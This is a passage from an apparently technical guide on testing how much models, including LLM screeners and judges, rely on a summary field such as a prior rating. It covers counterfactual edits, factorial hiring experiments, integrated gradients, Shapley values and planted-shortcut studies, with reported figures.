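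Without any history, GPT-4.1 was right on 215 of the 441 cases, or 49%, about the same as the older classifier. Some deference to the old label could therefore be reasonable if the aim were only to make the best guess. But a second check is meant to catch the first one's mistakes, and GPT-4.1 caught about half as many when it could see the old label as when it couldn't.

### Newer models and close calls

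Yao and colleagues tested the more recent models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 in November 2026. They edited the recorded decisions on similar past cases, whereas the prior-score experiment edited an earlier verdict on the same case. Each model received a written policy, a request for a refund or an insurance payment, and three past cases that differed from the request in only a few details. Switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 54 points for DeepSeek and 31 points for each of the other two. Those tests used fictional policies. With paraphrases of nine real policies, the rate rose by 42 points for DeepSeek and 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

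The researchers had selected these requests because they were close calls, which DeepSeek approved in some trial runs and denied in others. In a separate test, they took the past cases from a different request under the same policy. Switching the decisions in those cases moved approval by 11.5 points on the close calls and by 4 points on requests outside that selection. It had practically no effect on requests that DeepSeek always denied when it saw no past cases.

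*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a more extreme case of the same dependence. In its experiment, gpt-oss-120B ignored a suggested number when asked about a fact it could recall, but returned almost exactly that number when asked about an invented quantity. Reliance thus depends partly on what other information the model has. If the university tests only outstanding applicants, it may find no flips, and if it tests only borderline ones, it will overstate the effect on a typical file. It makes sense to report the two groups separately.

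### When the output should change

Sometimes an edit should change a model's output a lot. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) studies the task of deciding whether records in two databases refer to the same thing. A film and the series it belongs to, for example, may share a name and a director but are different things. A matching system labels each pair "match" or "non-match", and a language model acting as a judge scores from 0 to 10 how well justified that decision is. Ravideshik and Kejriwal reversed the decision shown to the judge and left the records unchanged. If the original decision was right, the reversed one is wrong, so a good judge should give it a much lower score.

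They measured the average size of the change, the share of pairs whose score changed by more than 2 points, and a label-following rate. This rate is the share of pairs whose score fell when "match" became "non-match" or rose when "non-match" became "match". Half the pairs were originally matches. If all the original decisions were right, a perfect judge's score would fall for every pair, so its label-following rate would be 50%. Only a rate well above that suggests that the judge's score follows whatever label it sees.

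With detailed instructions, scores moved by more than 2 points for 53–99% of pairs, depending on the judge, the data and the matching system. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three judges, always reacted most. Ravideshik and Kejriwal call this greater sensitivity in stronger models a paradox, but add that stronger judges may be better at noticing a reversed decision, and the results fit that explanation. On one pair of databases, Opus changed its score by more than 2 points for 99% and 95% of pairs with the two matching systems, and its label-following rates were 50% and 47%, close to a perfect judge's. It also agreed best with human scores. GPT-4o-mini changed its score by more than 2 points on only 62–64% of the same pairs, which is more worrying, because a judge that gives similar scores to a decision and its opposite isn't evaluating the decision.

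The clearest sign of label-following came from a dataset with nearly identical names, where all three judges had rates of 70–80% with one matching system and minimal instructions. When the judges could see the decision, their AUROC for telling right decisions from wrong ones ranged from 0.12 to 0.87. This also counts against them, but the label may not be the cause. The non-matches were random pairs, so nearly all the wrong decisions must have been false matches between similar records, which are hard to judge with or without a label. If human labels are available, a more direct test is to count how often the judge gives the correct decision the higher of its two scores.

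### Removing a pacemaker from an X-ray

Image generators allow the same kind of test on medical images. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues used one to add or remove pacemakers and chest drains in X-rays and ruler marks in photographs of skin. To check the method, they trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart, using three sets of X-rays in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the patients with the condition had a pacemaker. Adding or removing the pacemaker changed the predicted probability of an enlarged heart by an average of 0.36, 0.15 and 0.12 respectively, ignoring the direction of the change.

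The third classifier's training data were balanced, so using pacemakers would not have helped it, and most of its average change of 0.12 is probably a side effect of the editing. Its signed changes almost cancelled out, averaging 0.02 or less. For the first classifier, removing a pacemaker lowered the probability by 0.40 and adding one raised it by 0.26. The average size of a change can suggest reliance where there is none, and the signed mean shift helps to distinguish reliance from side effects of editing.

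Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2025) edited a classifier's internal activations instead of the scans in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification Through Counterfactual Analysis*. The classifier was designed to detect Parkinson's disease, using brain scans of 835 people from nine sites. Removing site information lowered its AUROC from 0.74 to 0.65, while removing sex information changed it by only 0.004.

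An edit can also fail to remove its target. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Gurram (2026) erased polyps, tumours and other findings from medical images, and nine leading models still reported 41–62% of them. But two trainee physicians, who did not know which images had been edited, also reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images, so some of the models' answers may have been correct. The evidence is stronger for colonoscopy, where the physicians' readings suggested that the erasures had worked and the models still reported 45% of the erased polyps. Gurram also used the same tool to erase an area of the same shape elsewhere in each image, to separate the effect of losing the finding from the effect of editing.

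Some objects may be impossible to edit out cleanly. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed arrows, circles and similar marks from 200 images in medical exam questions, which lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by 3.55 points and made little difference to some other models. They did not try to remove tubes and implants, because that could change the medical content of the image.

### Edits that contradict the rest of the file

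Like shuffling, an edit can create improbable files, such as one that pairs an outstanding applicant with the lowest rating. A language model may discount the rating because it contradicts the rest of the file, or treat it as evidence that the committee knew about a serious problem the file doesn't mention. Either way, the result is a poor guide to how the model uses ratings that fit the rest of the file.

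The simplest precaution is to make smaller edits, replacing a rating only with one that similar applicants have received, as in conditional permutation. If the file also contains the committee's comments, a changed rating may contradict them. Rewriting the comments to match, perhaps with a second language model, removes the contradiction, but the test then measures reliance on the rating and comments together.

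One can also measure how much the contradiction matters. Yao and colleagues paired each recorded decision, "approve" or "deny", with past cases that deserved approval and with past cases that deserved denial, so half the combinations were contradictory. Compared with the same cases with no recorded decision, "deny" lowered DeepSeek's approval rate by 30.5 points when it fitted the facts of the past cases and by 27.5 when it contradicted them. "Approve" raised the rate by 11.0 points when it fitted and by 14.4 when it didn't. Contradictory decisions had about as much influence as consistent ones, so the contradictions don't explain the effect, at least in that experiment.

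Some contradictory files are realistic, because committees make mistakes and clerks enter the wrong digit. A university that wants to know what its model does with a wrong rating has to test it on files where the rating doesn't fit the rest of the file. It can keep those results separate from the results for plausible edits, since they show how the model behaves when the field is wrong rather than how much it relies on the field in ordinary use.

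## Randomised applicant profiles in hiring

Researchers who study hiring often write applicant profiles from scratch instead of making counterfactual edits, which change one field of an existing profile and keep the rest. In a *factorial design*, they choose a few values for each field, such as three levels of experience and two degrees, write a profile for every combination, and have the model score them all. They then regress the score on the fields. Each coefficient shows how much the score depends on that field, averaged over the other fields.

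In real files, the fields are correlated. Applicants with the required skills tend to have more experience, and recruiters who read their CVs give them higher scores. If a model favours these applicants, the files can't show which field it is responding to. In a full factorial set, every value of one field occurs equally often with every value of the others, so the fields are uncorrelated.

Covering every combination of ten fields with two values each takes 1,024 profiles. Researchers can instead draw the values at random, which survey researchers call a conjoint experiment. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) reports one in which 1,725 people with hiring experience made a total of 22,195 choices between pairs of invented CVs. Researchers usually report the average marginal component effect, which *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) defines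 as the mean change in the probability of being chosen when one value of a field replaces a reference value.

### A recruiter's score as one more field

Suppose a company wants to know how much its screening model relies on a recruiter's earlier score from 1 to 5. The company writes eight profiles, and the model rates each from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented.

| Required skills | Experience | Rating if recruiter's score is 2 | Rating if recruiter's score is 5 |
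|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 year | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| No | 5 years | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Yes | 1 year | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| Yes | 5 years | 6.0 | 7.6 |

Let $R$ be 1 for a recruiter's score of 5 and 0 for a score of 2, let $S$ be 1 if the applicant has the skills, and let $E$ be 1 for five years of experience. The regression gives

$$\text{rating} = 3.6 + 2.8R + 1.1S + 0.7E$$

Because the design is balanced, each coefficient is the difference between two averages. The four profiles with a high recruiter's score average 7.3 and the other four average 4.5, so the recruiter's score has a weight of 2.8, more than skills and experience combined. If the company's real files contained only applicants who were strong on all three fields or weak on all three, it would see ratings of 7.6 and 3.0 and could not tell how much each field contributed to the difference.

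The equation leaves out an interaction. Having the skills adds 2.0 points when the recruiter's score is low and only 0.2 when it is high. The coefficient of 1.1 is the average of these two effects and doesn't match either. The company probably most needs to know that the model almost stops using skills when the recruiter's score is high. Adding the product $R \times S$ to the regression would reveal the interaction, with a coefficient of −1.8. The equation without the product explains 91% of the variation in the ratings, so a good fit doesn't rule out a missing interaction.

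The weights also depend on the values the company chose. Comparing recruiter's scores of 4 and 5 would probably produce a smaller weight than comparing 2 and 5. As with shuffling, some combinations, such as a high recruiter's score with missing skills, may be rare in real files, but here they count as much as the others. The weights may therefore differ from the model's average reliance on each feature in real files.

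### Implicit weights in freelancer hiring

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, applied this design to profiles modelled on Malt, the freelance marketplace where they work. They created 10,800 profiles of software developers and 16 project descriptions, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the probability of hiring from 0 to 10 for all 172,800 pairs. The values they list would give 21,600 profiles, so some fields may not have varied independently. They repeated each request three times, and only 2.48% of pairs got different scores.

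The weights are relative to a candidate who matches the project on every point and has a strong reputation on the platform.

| Difference from the reference candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than required | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Distantly related skills | −0.7 |
| Only one completed project | −0.56 |
| Prefers remote work when the project is on site | −0.5 |
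| Closely related skills | −0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |

Daily rates above or below the client's target lowered the score by between 0.3 and 0.6 points. Female and Arabic-sounding names had almost no average effect. The regression explained 90% of the variation, and a random forest, which can pick up interactions, explained 93%, so interactions probably mattered less than in the invented example.

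Of these fields, reputation is the most similar to a recruiter's score. It combines the number of completed projects, the clients' star rating and a badge, and these did not vary independently. The rating was either five stars or missing, and a freelancer without projects could have neither a rating nor a badge. The 1.2 points therefore measure the effect of having any track record, and the study did not test how the model treats a two-star rating. The badge's effect is easier to isolate because freelancers with five projects and five stars appeared both with and without it. Hoffmann and colleagues' subgroup percentages imply that removing the badge led to a drop of about 0.3 points, roughly the same as replacing the required skill with a closely related one.

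These results don't show that reputation matters more to this model than skills, because the profiles varied less in skills than in reputation. Even the "distantly related" developers knew JavaScript and differed only in the framework they used with it, whereas the reputation field ranged from nothing to the best available. The prompt also asked for the probability of hiring, and clients presumably consider reputation when they hire.

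The weights also changed with the task. When the model ranked three profiles together instead of scoring them one at a time, skills became by far the most important field and reputation mattered much less. In a repeat with writers of search-engine content, skills counted for more and female names lowered the score on average. These results all come from one fairly old model working in French.

### Taking qualifications away

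You can also test what a hiring screen relies on by removing the information it is supposed to use. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) started with 14 jobs in India and had GPT-5.6 write a résumé for each that met exactly the required qualifications. They then removed one, two or three of these, or added up to three preferred ones, in every combination. This produced 15 versions per job, for a total of 210 résumés. Four open-weight models judged each résumé 20 times.

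The researchers compared six response formats: shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four. The table gives the number of jobs, out of 14, in which the model's average judgement fell after the removals.

| Model | Shortlist or reject: one removed | Shortlist or reject: three removed | Score 0–100: one removed | Score 0–100: three removed |
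|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 2 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 | 14 |

Even a small fall counts, so random fluctuation in the scores would produce about 7 falls out of 14. This makes 11 weaker evidence than it looks. The results for three removals are well beyond chance.

Removing three required qualifications hardly changed Nemotron's shortlisting. If a screen like this still rejects some applicants, it may be choosing between them on some other basis, with a recruiter's score an obvious candidate, or it may just be lenient. MiniMax's average score for a backend engineer fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost its evidence of programming interfaces, databases and testing, yet MiniMax shortlisted every version every time. The lower score was still above 53, the cut-off that best reproduced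 its shortlisting decisions across all the jobs. A company testing for reliance on any field should therefore ask the model for a score, even if it will only use a yes or no.

In a regression of the scores on individual qualifications, also for the backend engineer job, removing the database evidence lowered GPT-OSS's score by 19.6 points and removing the testing evidence lowered it by 3.7. With DeepSeek, removing the testing evidence raised the score by 2.0 points. Across all jobs and models, the three required qualifications had detectably different effects in 39 of 56 cases when the output was a score, but in only 15 when it was a shortlisting decision.

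The checklist was less reliable than one might expect. DeepSeek noticed 87% of the missing qualifications, but MiniMax noticed only 26%. Some of the edits may have been too subtle, since human experts agreed with the intended order of the résumés in only 80% of their judgements, even though they saw the changes highlighted.

When the models compared résumés directly, the order of the résumés affected their choices, although it was irrelevant. All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, by 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek. These two chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. In rankings of four résumés, the strongest did best when it was listed last. A tester who plants a recruiter's score in one of two résumés therefore needs to run the comparison in both orders.

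### Choosing the better candidate

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had already used a similar construction in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, which tested nine models on 186 job advertisements. Each model saw two résumés, one with all the relevant qualifications of the other plus one to three more, and could choose either or decline to choose. When the résumés differed by one qualification, the models picked the better candidate in 44% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model and on which system had written the résumés. When they differed by three, the range was 73% to 99%. Claude Sonnet 4 performed best.

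A model can score low because it often declines to choose between candidates. For software engineers, Llama 3.3 70B was right 72% of the time and declined to choose 26% of the time, so it picked the weaker candidate in only about 2% of pairs. For most of the models, over 80% of errors were refusals to choose. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which usually erred by choosing the weaker candidate.

Pairs of résumés with identical qualifications reveal more about a model's use of other cues. These résumés differed in wording and in signs of race or gender, such as a name or an award, and the correct response was to decline to choose. Gemma 3 12B still chose one of the two software engineers in 63% of pairs, while GPT-5 did so in 2%. Gemma's choices must have depended on something other than qualifications. The overall accuracy figures are probably optimistic, because accuracy fell by an average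 of 9 points on anonymised real résumés.

Presentation alone can strongly affect small models. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and rewrote their résumés in four ways, for example as paragraphs or with errors like those software makes when extracting text from a file. The rewriting changed between 28.5% and 45.6% of pairwise rankings, depending on the model. A fifth of the pairs consisted of equally qualified candidates, for whom even breaking a tie counts as a change. Still, Llama-3.1-8B changed 29.6% of its rankings, although it ranked the better candidate higher in 78% of the pairs with a known order. This is another reason to keep the layout fixed when planting a recruiter's score.

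### Names, credentials and framing

In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested a wider range of cues with a method called ICE-Guard. They wrote 3,000 short cases in ten domains, including hiring, lending and criminal justice. Each case had two versions that differed in a person's name, the prestige of a credential or source ("authority"), or whether the wording was positive or negative ("framing"). Across 11 models, the average flip rate was 5.8% for authority, 5.0% for framing and 2.2% for names.

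The difference between authority and framing could easily be due to chance. Each model judged only ten cases for each combination of domain and cue, so each average rests on about 1,100 decisions, and chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.8 points. Both averages are close to the 5% of decisions that changed in a control test, where the researchers altered only punctuation or a synonym. But that control figure may be too high for the main test, since swapping names changed fewer decisions than swapping synonyms did.

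The authority flip rate in hiring was 10.9% (12 of 110 decisions), with a 95% interval from 6.4% to 18.1%. This is reasonable evidence that prestige affects some hiring decisions, but only a rough estimate of how many.

The highest rate was 22.6%, for authority in finance, and Basu and Chakraborty's example is close to a test of a summary feature. A company's accounts come with a "strong buy" recommendation from either JP Morgan's top-rated analyst or a retail investor's blog. The edit changes the recommendation's source but not its content. A model whose output changes is giving the summary some weight, though the test doesn't show whether it should.

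The study also had the model extract a fixed list of facts, which a simple program then turned into a decision. In hiring, this reduced the flip rate to zero. If a company left the recruiter's score off the list, the score could affect the decision only by changing how the model read the other facts. The method depends on the model extracting facts consistently. With GPT-5.2, the flip rate across all domains rose from 3.7% to 6.2%.

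### The missing direct test

A direct test would add a recruiter's rating or a match score from applicant-tracking software to a hiring prompt and vary it independently of the CV. A search found no such study, so the hiring evidence is only indirect. A match score is a realistic input, since *Humanless Resources?*, Privacy International's 2026 investigation of two recruitment platforms, discusses AI-generated match scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly this design, but its judges graded texts, not applicants.

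*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) came close to directly testing whether models rely on a summary score. Its models rated confident and hesitant answers to ten interview questions, then used the completed score sheets in a final prompt to decide whether the candidate should advance. Because the ratings depended on the answers, the experiment can't separate the ratings' influence from that of the answers. Pairing the hesitant answers with the score sheet for the confident ones would have tested this directly.

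In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared language models with the match score produced by their employer, the recruitment software company Eightfold, on about 10,000 real applications. The match score predicted which candidates succeeded, for example by getting an interview or an offer, with an AUROC of 0.85. The best language models reached 0.77, but they were never given the score. If recruiters could see the score when they chose whom to interview, part of the 0.85 reflects the score's influence on those outcomes.

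In the closest evidence, the summary feature is a sentence rather than a number. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had language models summarise résumés in three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed the applicant's fit for the job. They made eight versions of each summary from résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Two other model runs, acting as judges, then scored the applicants from 1 to 10 using the original résumé, the fourth sentence alone or the whole summary.

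The researchers examined the tenth of cases in which the fourth sentence varied most in how much initiative it credited to the applicant. Scores for the eight versions differed by at least 2 points in 33.9% of these cases when the judges saw only that sentence, 15.2% when they saw the whole summary and 7.2% when they saw the résumé. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the assessment anchors the score even when the facts are available. That is plausible, but across all cases the whole summary produced hardly more variation than the résumé did. The three factual sentences also varied somewhat between versions, and no judge saw them without the fourth, so the experiment can't show how much of the 15.2% came from the assessment.

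## Attribution scores

A regression on invented profiles gives each field's average weight across many applicants. An *attribution* method divides credit for the model's output on a single file among that file's fields. If a model puts an applicant's chance of an offer at 98%, the method might credit 72 percentage points to the committee's rating and 24 to the essay. The method needs no labels, so it works on new applications as well as old ones. For the same reason, the scores don't measure accuracy, and a field gets credit for moving the prediction even if it moved it in the wrong direction.

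### Integrated gradients

Suppose the university's model is

$$p = \sigma(-4 + 6r + 2s)$$

where $r$ is the committee's rating and $s$ is a score for the essay, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\sigma$ is the function that logistic regression uses to convert a sum into a probability. For an applicant with top marks on both, $p$ is 0.98. One could measure a field's influence by its gradient, the slope of the output as the field changes. But here the gradients are only 0.11 for the rating and 0.04 for the essay, because the model is so sure of the offer that a slightly lower rating would make little difference. Researchers call this *saturation*. It affects exactly the confident predictions that a leaked field tends to produce.

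*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, gets round saturation by averaging the slope along a straight line from an uninformative input, the *baseline*, to the real one. For a model $f$, a real input $x$ and a baseline $b$, field $j$ gets

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; (x_j - b_j)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\big(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_j}$$

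Software computes the sum on the right, using the slope at $m$ evenly spaced points. With a baseline of 0 for both fields, $p$ rises from 0.02 to 0.98 along the line, mostly in the middle. The rating gets a credit of 0.72 and the essay 0.24, which add up to 0.96, the total change in the output. With enough steps, the credits always add up to the total change.

The choice of baseline strongly affects the scores, because the factor $(x_j - b_j)$ is zero for any field that equals its baseline value. For example, an applicant with the best essay and the lowest rating has a $p$ of 0.12, but would have a $p$ of 0.98 with the top rating. With a baseline of 0, the rating still gets a score of zero for this rejection. Using the average applicant as the baseline fixes this case, but then an average rating always gets a score of zero.

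The method also needs the model's gradients, which a supplier's interface usually hides. It doesn't work directly on decision trees, whose output changes in jumps and has a slope of zero everywhere else.

### Shapley values and the two ways to leave a field out

Shapley values only require running the model. The idea comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way for a team to share its winnings. Imagine revealing an applicant's fields one at a time in random order. Each new field changes the output one would expect from the model, and a field's Shapley value is the average change at the moment of its own appearance, over all possible orders. With $d$ fields in the set $F$, and $v(S)$ for the expected output when only the fields in $S$ are known,

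$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the fields in $S$ come before field $j$. The values add up to the difference between the output for this applicant and the average output. An exact calculation needs $v$ for every subset of the fields, and 20 fields have over a million subsets. Software such as SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, therefore often approximates the values.

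The formula leaves open what $v(S)$ means. Most models can't run with half their fields missing, so something has to fill the gaps, and there are two common choices:

$$v_{\text{interventional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{-S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The *interventional* version fills the missing fields with values from randomly chosen files, regardless of the known fields. This breaks the links between fields and, like permutation importance, creates files that could not exist. The *conditional* version uses only values consistent with the known fields, so if an applicant has excellent grades, a missing rating is filled with the kind that such applicants receive.

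The interventional and conditional versions can give the same field very different scores. Suppose the committee's rating appears three times in each file, in the database, on a cover sheet and in an email, and the model reads only the database entry. The interventional version gives all the credit to the database entry and none to the other two copies, because changing them never changes the output. Under the conditional version, whichever copy comes first reveals the rating, and the other two then add nothing. Each copy comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit, including the two that the model never reads.

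The same effect occurs, more weakly, when fields are only partly correlated. If good essays tend to earn high ratings, knowing the essay raises the expected rating, so the conditional version gives the essay credit even if the model only copies the rating. An auditor could wrongly conclude from those scores that the model uses the essay. The interventional version is therefore the right one for measuring reliance, even though it creates impossible files. The conditional version is more useful for finding other fields that carry the rating's information, which the university would need to identify before deleting the rating and retraining. When fields are correlated, a report of "SHAP values" is hard to interpret unless it specifies the version.

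### How similar fields split the credit

Even a method that credits only the fields a model uses can hide a leak that appears in several copies. Suppose the rating appears in four identical columns and training splits its weight of 6 evenly among them, 1.5 each. A common penalty on the squares of the weights produces this split, since $4 \times 1.5^2 = 9$ is much less than $6^2 = 36$. The model's predictions don't change, but integrated gradients now gives each copy 0.18. The essay, still at 0.24, becomes the top-ranked field, although the four copies together account for three quarters of the change in the output.

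Interventional Shapley values also divide the credit equally here, because fields that play the same role in the model and have the same values must get the same share. Adding up the group's credit would fix the ranking, but someone first has to identify the group, which is easy with four identical columns but much harder when the copies are noisy or when one is a number and another is a sentence.

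### Planted words in text

Researchers usually test attribution methods by planting a shortcut, so that they know which feature a method should identify. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) uses a summary feature as its motivating example. Earlier researchers had found that classifiers trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a phrase like "3 out of 10". Bastings and colleagues wanted to know which attribution method would reveal this kind of reliance.

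They took two sets of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments, and added 20% more examples containing made-up words that determined the label. In the simplest version, a single word determined the label. In the others, a word counted only if a second word was also present, or the order of two words determined the label. They trained two kinds of language model on each dataset, BERT and an older design called an LSTM. On test examples where only the planted words predicted the label, these models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained without the planted words were right 50% of the time. So the models trained with the planted words must have relied on them.

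The table shows what share of the top-ranked words were planted, from the worst to the best of nine tests. These models represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector, so the word's gradient is also a vector, which one can summarise by its length or by the average of its entries. LIME, the last method, hides random subsets of the words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions.

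| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Average of the gradient | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder word as baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

Gradient length, the crudest method, was nearly perfect for BERT and mediocre for the LSTM. Integrated gradients did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. Its results on BERT depended heavily on the baseline but hardly changed when the number of steps rose from 100 to 1,000. Success with one planted word didn't carry over to two. For example, multiplying the LSTM's gradient by its input always found single planted words, but found only 35% of the planted words in one of the two-word tests.

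These results come from one training run per model, and both models are now old, so the ranking of methods is mainly of historical interest. The procedure is still useful because an auditor can plant a cue of the suspected kind in a copy of the training data, check that the retrained model relies on it, and see which attribution methods find the cue before trusting any of them on the real model.

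### When the user doesn't know what to look for

A planted word is easy to score because the tester knows what it is. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the person reading the explanation does not know the cue. They trained image classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as relying on the cue if more than 85% of its answers switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

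They then compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For the hand X-rays, integrated gradients scored 0.67 on the model that relied on the tag and 0.46 on the normal model. For the dogs, the scores were 0.79 and 0.77, so the map highlighted the tag almost as strongly for the normal model, which ignored it. The blurred background was hard to detect with any of the attribution methods, even for someone who knew about it.

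In the second part of the study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some saw only predictions. Others also saw an attribution map, the training images that most influenced the prediction, or the results of TCAV, a method that tests whether a concept named by the user affects the output. The first group of participants did not know that there might be a misleading cue. They gave the defective classifier a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds. When the researchers warned participants about possible cues, the median fell to 2 with TCAV but stayed at 3 with the other two.

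Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who did not know about the cue. That is fair if the aim is for people to reject the model, since the defective classifier's median rating of 3 is the middle of the scale. But the explanations made people more cautious. Unwarned participants who saw attribution maps gave the normal classifier a median rating of 4 and the defective one 3. Those who saw influential training images gave both a 3, so their caution was not a response to the defect.

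*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) later proposed a way to compare all kinds of explanation on unknown cues and suggested, more optimistically than earlier work, that some of them may be effective. Other researchers have studied why attribution maps highlight cues that a model ignores, tested attribution on leaked database columns, and built methods based on the inner workings of language models.

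### Bright watermarks

In a well-known success of attribution, the attribution map for a horse classifier highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was much more common on pictures of horses than on the other class. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method had detected what the classifier learned.

One study used 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs and trained three sets of networks. For the first set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. For the second, it appeared on half of each, so it did not help distinguish them. The third set was trained on images without watermarks. The first set clearly relied on the watermark, because its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was equally common on both animals. The second set's AUROC was about 0.89 on both kinds of test.

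All five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and one based on Shapley values, assigned the watermarked area roughly twice the average credit for every set of networks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45–67% of the variation in this score, but whether the watermark had been informative or useless in training explained only 2–3%. The score was higher when the watermark had been informative, but the difference was far too small to be useful for a single image. The score was highest for networks trained without watermarks.

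An edge-detection filter, which uses no model, also highlighted the watermark. Clark and colleagues conclude that visual salience, such as brightness and sharp edges, drives attribution much more than information about the label does. Reversing the colour code, so that high numbers meant dark pixels, left accuracy unchanged. But for two of the methods, the watermarked area then got less credit than the same area without the watermark, and for integrated gradients this happened with two of the three sets of networks. This may be because, with a baseline of zero, the factor $(x_j - b_j)$ in the formula is large for any pixel with a high number, so reversing the code moves credit from bright areas to dark ones.

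The experiments covered one type of image network and used each method's default settings. The result doesn't transfer directly to admissions files, because a column in a table has no edges, but the formula still contains the same factor. With a baseline of zero, a rating coded from 1 to 6, with 6 as the best, gets the most credit for the strongest applicants. If the code were reversed, it would get the most credit for the weakest. In an attribution map of an image, a bright patch over a hospital tag is no evidence that the model relies on the tag. Editing the tag out and running the model again is a much better test.

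### Leaked columns in relational databases

The most direct test for leaked fields is *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning*, a September 2026 study by researchers at the software company SAP. It concerns pretrained models that predict from several linked tables, using labelled examples supplied with the new cases and no further training. The researchers planted 20 columns, all derived from the label, in the labelled examples but not in the new cases. A university would create the same situation by supplying past files with the committee's rating and asking about an applicant who doesn't have one yet. Here the leak tends to lower the test score instead of raising it, because the model learns from the examples to use a column that the new cases lack.

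In one set of runs, the researchers planted three columns in the main table: an exact numerical copy of the label and two text versions. They scored every column with integrated gradients and used a cutoff to flag unusually high scores. They then removed all flagged columns and ran the model again. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a planted column ranked above an original one.

| Task | AUROC of ranking | Planted columns flagged | Original columns flagged | Macro-F1: clean | With leak | After removal |
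|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avito, user clicks | 0.91 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| Avito, user visits | 0.91 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| Event, user ignores | 0.99 | 3 of 3 | 16 | 0.722 | 0.470 | 0.612 |
| Event, user repeats | 1.00 | 3 of 3 | 16 | 0.626 | 0.530 | 0.566 |
| Trial, study outcome | 0.99 | 2 of 3 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.434 |

The ranking was good on all five tasks, but the cutoff didn't work properly on any of them. It flagged nothing on the Avito data, which matters less because the planted columns didn't change the model's score there. Only 1.54% of the test cases for user clicks are positive, so always predicting "no" would give a macro-F1 of 0.496, exactly the score in the table. On user visits, where 85% are positive, always predicting "yes" would give 0.460. The model evidently made the same prediction for nearly every user, with or without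 the leak.

On the Event data, the cutoff flagged all the planted columns and 16 legitimate ones. It flagged 17 columns even when there was no leak, and deleting those lowered macro-F1 on the first task from 0.722 to 0.622. So the incomplete recovery probably comes mostly from deleting useful columns.

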